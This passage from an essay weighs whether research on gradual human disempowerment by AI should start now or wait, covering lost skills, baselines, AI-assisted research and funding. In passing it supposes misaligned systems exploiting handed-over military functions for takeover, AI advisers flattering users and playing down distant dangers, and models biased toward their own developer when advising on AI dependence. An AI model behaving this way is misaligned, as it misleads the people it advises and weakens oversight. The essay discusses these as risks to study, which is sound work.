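A benefits office might hand its casework to AI and then lose 10% of its remaining experienced staff each year. Claimants would notice nothing because the software works well. If the office needed 60% of its original experienced staff to take the work back, it would lose that ability after five years (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), even though the decline is slow by most standards and 35% of those staff would remain after ten years. If researchers needed three years to establish that there was a problem, and the legislature needed another three to pass a law, the law would come a year too late.

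The office could still train new staff, so the loss is probably not permanent. Davidson's argument is strongest where people can relearn a skill quickly, or where other offices still have people who can teach it. It is weaker if the change is sudden, as in the model by Imas and colleagues, where all specialists keep their jobs until they all lose them at once.

One of the paper's authors gave a different reason for urgency, which is that gradual disempowerment may make a sudden takeover more likely. A misaligned system would have less left to do if an army had already handed over its logistics and intelligence analysis. People would then have to act before the takeover, even if they were losing influence slowly.

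Understanding does not always improve with time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Researchers who wait will have more to observe, but AI may change faster than their methods do.

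### Whether people would act on a warning

Davidson also tries to explain why leaders might see the danger but fail to stop it. They might expect humanity to waste most of its future but not expect to die themselves, which would give them only weak selfish reasons to act. Each group might even accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe in twenty years in exchange for more status before then. Davidson expects most people to refuse that trade, because they would have long and very comfortable lives to protect.

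Countries might also fail to verify one another's promises. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI before trusting it, but neither country would let a foreign AI do this until it trusted that AI. Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to cooperate. People might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if cooperation is hard.

Even a strong incentive may lead people to work on the wrong thing. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens living on a basic income would feel forced to become full-time activists, because persuading the government would be their only way to get ahead. They could spend much of that effort competing with one another for larger payments, and little of it keeping control of the state.

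The argument for waiting also assumes that AI will give good advice. Duvenaud expects people to notice AI systems' biases but trust them anyway, as they do with Wikipedia, because nearly everyone will lack a better source. But even a trusted AI may give little help. An AI that follows its users' wishes will also respect their wish not to question a cherished belief. One participant in the debate imagined an AI that warns someone that their society is losing control and must massively reform its government, but then declines to help because it can't give advice on destabilizing governments.

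In Davidson's scenario, the systems that flatter their users remain accurate where anyone can check them but play down distant dangers. The developers also do less and less research into what people are losing, so the research that Davidson would postpone might never happen. Davidson thinks things are unlikely to go that far, because systems trained to be truthful on checkable questions may be truthful on others too, and the developers' staff would want honest advice.

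An office that depends on AI may also get biased advice about AI. Researchers could test today's models for this by giving them identical records from an office and asking whether the office should bring outsourced work back to its own staff. Half of the prompts would describe the contractor as a human firm, and half as the company that built the model. If the model was more reluctant to recommend bringing the work back when the contractor was its own developer, nobody should plan to rely on its successors' advice about dependence on AI.

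### Which research AI could do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much its agents speed up its own research. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without human intervention in March and 46% by October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks had changed by October, so part of the rise may reflect researchers' better choices about what to delegate.

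The rate also depends on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

Some of the research on gradual disempowerment consists of tasks that might each take a person a few hours. Gilens and Page's study of US policy, for example, covered about 81 proposals a year and ended in 2002. Extending it to 2026 would add roughly 1,940 proposals. If a person needs three hours to find the survey for each proposal and determine what the government did, the work would take about 5,800 hours, or three years for one researcher.

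Suppose AI agents do 46% of these tasks correctly and a person spends 20 minutes checking each answer. Checking takes about 650 hours, and redoing the failures takes another 3,150. The total is 3,800 hours, so the agents save only about a third of the work. If they got 80% right, they would save more than two-thirds.

The rate might be quite different for this kind of work. Deciding whether a policy changed often takes judgment, and The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticized their agents' research judgment. Much of the other work is easier to specify. For example, agents could run Sharma and colleagues' prompts on public chat logs, repeat the oil studies under different assumptions, and check the arithmetic in new papers.

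According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's staff currently decide what to do, and agents carry out well-defined parts of the work. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which might be able to design studies of gradual disempowerment as well as carry them out.

People will still have to check the results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from one of its models. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. An index of human influence would be harder to check, because nobody can prove that it gives too much weight to culture in the way that a mathematician can prove that a sign is wrong.

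Letting AI measure people's influence over AI also creates a conflict of interest. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, on a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Human raters should check a random sample of the AI ratings in any similar measure of human influence.

More capable AI can't shorten a study that has to follow the same people for five years. It also can't give itself access to a ministry, or find out what officials could do before they started using AI.

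### What delay would cost

The clearest drawback of waiting is that researchers lose the chance to measure a baseline. In a made-up country, officials change their decision after 60% of residents' objections. In 2028 AI starts drafting the decisions, and the figure falls three points a year to 51% in 2030, where it stays. In a second made-up country, the figure has always been 51%. Researchers who started measuring in 2031 would find 51% in both countries and, without earlier records, couldn't tell that the first had declined.

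| Year | Influence falls from 2028 | Influence never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 51% |
| 2028 | 57% | 51% |
| 2029 | 54% | 51% |
| 2030 | 51% | 51% |
| 2031 | 51% | 51% |
| 2032 | 51% | 51% |

Researchers who start measuring in 2030 get the same figures in both countries, so no later analysis of those figures can tell the countries apart. Researchers who start in 2027 can tell them apart by 2030. If each yearly figure has a standard error of two points, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The three-point fall in 2028 could easily be chance, but the nine-point fall by 2030 is more than three times the standard error, which is enough to establish the decline.

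One year is still a short baseline. The figure might have been falling by three points a year since 2020, and a series that began in 2027 wouldn't show this. Researchers could check for such a trend by including districts that adopt AI later. If influence fell just as fast in those districts before they adopted it, AI drafting would probably not be the cause.

Researchers can reconstruct some baselines afterward. Charles Keeling began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in Hawaii in 1958, and scientists later extended the record back hundreds of thousands of years using air trapped in ice. Tax records, council minutes and old opinion polls can provide baselines for studying disempowerment, as payroll records did for Brynjolfsson and colleagues. AI will make such records cheaper to analyze.

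Researchers have to record how well officials work without AI, how many planted errors they catch, and what residents want before an assistant helps them express it, because nobody can reconstruct these things later. They also need to save chat logs and approval records before companies and agencies delete them. Comparison groups disappear too, because a trial that gives AI to half of a country's offices is possible only while the other half work without it.

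Laws may also be harder to pass later because people may have less leverage by then. Douglas expects red tape against gradual disempowerment to fail in the long term but considers it "pretty crucial" in the short term.

Davidson's proposal for protecting people's incomes shows why timing matters. The state would give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly returns. A grant of $250,000 at a 4% return would pay $10,000 a year. People would need to win the grant only once, rather than defend a yearly payment every year. Such grants would cost a country of 50 million people $12.5 trillion, so no government could fund them all at once, but a law passed now could direct future AI taxes into the accounts. The state would still have to respect people's ownership of the accounts.

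Governments may also decide who should build AGI before there is good evidence about gradual disempowerment. The colleague at Forethought thought that taking gradual disempowerment seriously would, in practice, mainly strengthen the case for a single project, perhaps run by several countries, but was very unsure about this and open to changing their mind. Douglas guesses that putting development in one nationalized laboratory would probably reduce racing and misalignment, but might make a coup more likely and leave citizens with less power against the state. Research on whether to centralize development will be of little use once such a laboratory exists.

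Formal theory can wait more safely, because it doesn't rely on records that will disappear. Douglas wants a theory of how a civilization and its members shape each other's goals, perhaps an extension of game theory to agents made up of other agents. It might explain, for instance, why the US Constitution does not lead to centralized power.

Douglas expects this theory to need help from well-aligned AI but says trying sooner "can't hurt". Most of the pieces may already exist, and the solution may look obvious in retrospect. But Douglas also thinks that finding it could set off a scramble for power, and would prefer this to happen while people still have a fair amount of influence, which is a reason not to leave the theory too late.

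| Task | Cost of waiting three years | What AI could contribute now |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring officials' unaided skill and how well they catch errors | High: nobody can recover the baseline | Writing test cases and helping to score them |
| Saving chat logs and approval records | High: companies and agencies may delete them | Little, since the owners must agree to save them |
| Trials in offices that do not yet use AI | High where AI is spreading fast | Help with design and analysis |
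| Laws that protect people's incomes or roles | Possibly high: people may have less leverage | Drafts and cost estimates |
| Advice on who should build AGI | High if governments decide first | Comparing arguments and modeling outcomes |
| Extending the data on opinion and policy | Low if the polls and records survive | Much of the work, with human checking |
| Historical studies and simulations | Low | Much of the work |
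| Formal theory | Probably low | Proofs, once someone states the problem precisely |

### What starting early would cost

An early measure can lock in a poor definition. In 1934 Simon Kuznets, who led the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress that the figure was a poor guide to the nation's welfare. Governments still often treat its successor, gross domestic product, as a measure of progress.

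Later researchers might also hesitate to redefine an index of human influence, because doing so would break a continuous series. To avoid this, researchers could keep the raw material (the case files, planted errors and residents' original statements) and leave the index for later. A team with a better definition could then score the old material. Keeping the files would create privacy risks, and researchers would still have to guess which material a later definition might need.

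A sudden influx of researchers could also do harm. One person who works on the problem warned that many newcomers with a strongly utilitarian outlook might distort the discussion, even if each of them was reasonable.

Research on gradual disempowerment could also draw people and money away from research on misalignment and coups. Duvenaud thinks that work on AI turning against its developers is still underfunded "in absolute terms", but suspects that it and gradual disempowerment need somewhat different skills. Baseline studies mainly need labor economists, survey researchers and auditors, few of whom would otherwise work on misalignment. Funding is easier to move between the two problems than people are, so competition for it is more direct.

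William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the movement should spread its people and money over more causes. The essay's list of causes includes gradual disempowerment, AI safety and AI-enabled coups.

This could be right even if Davidson is correct that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than the other two dangers. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that 1,000 people work on misalignment and coups and 20 on gradual disempowerment, and that each doubling of the people working on a danger reduces it by the same proportion. The value of one more person is then proportional to the size of the danger divided by the number of people already working on it. That value is five times as high in the smaller field (0.1/20) as in the larger one (1/1,000), and it would stay higher until the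 smaller field had 100 people.

These headcounts are invented, and the calculation assumes that early researchers make progress. If the colleague at Forethought is right that the problem is barely tractable, the next researcher might do more good by working on misalignment.
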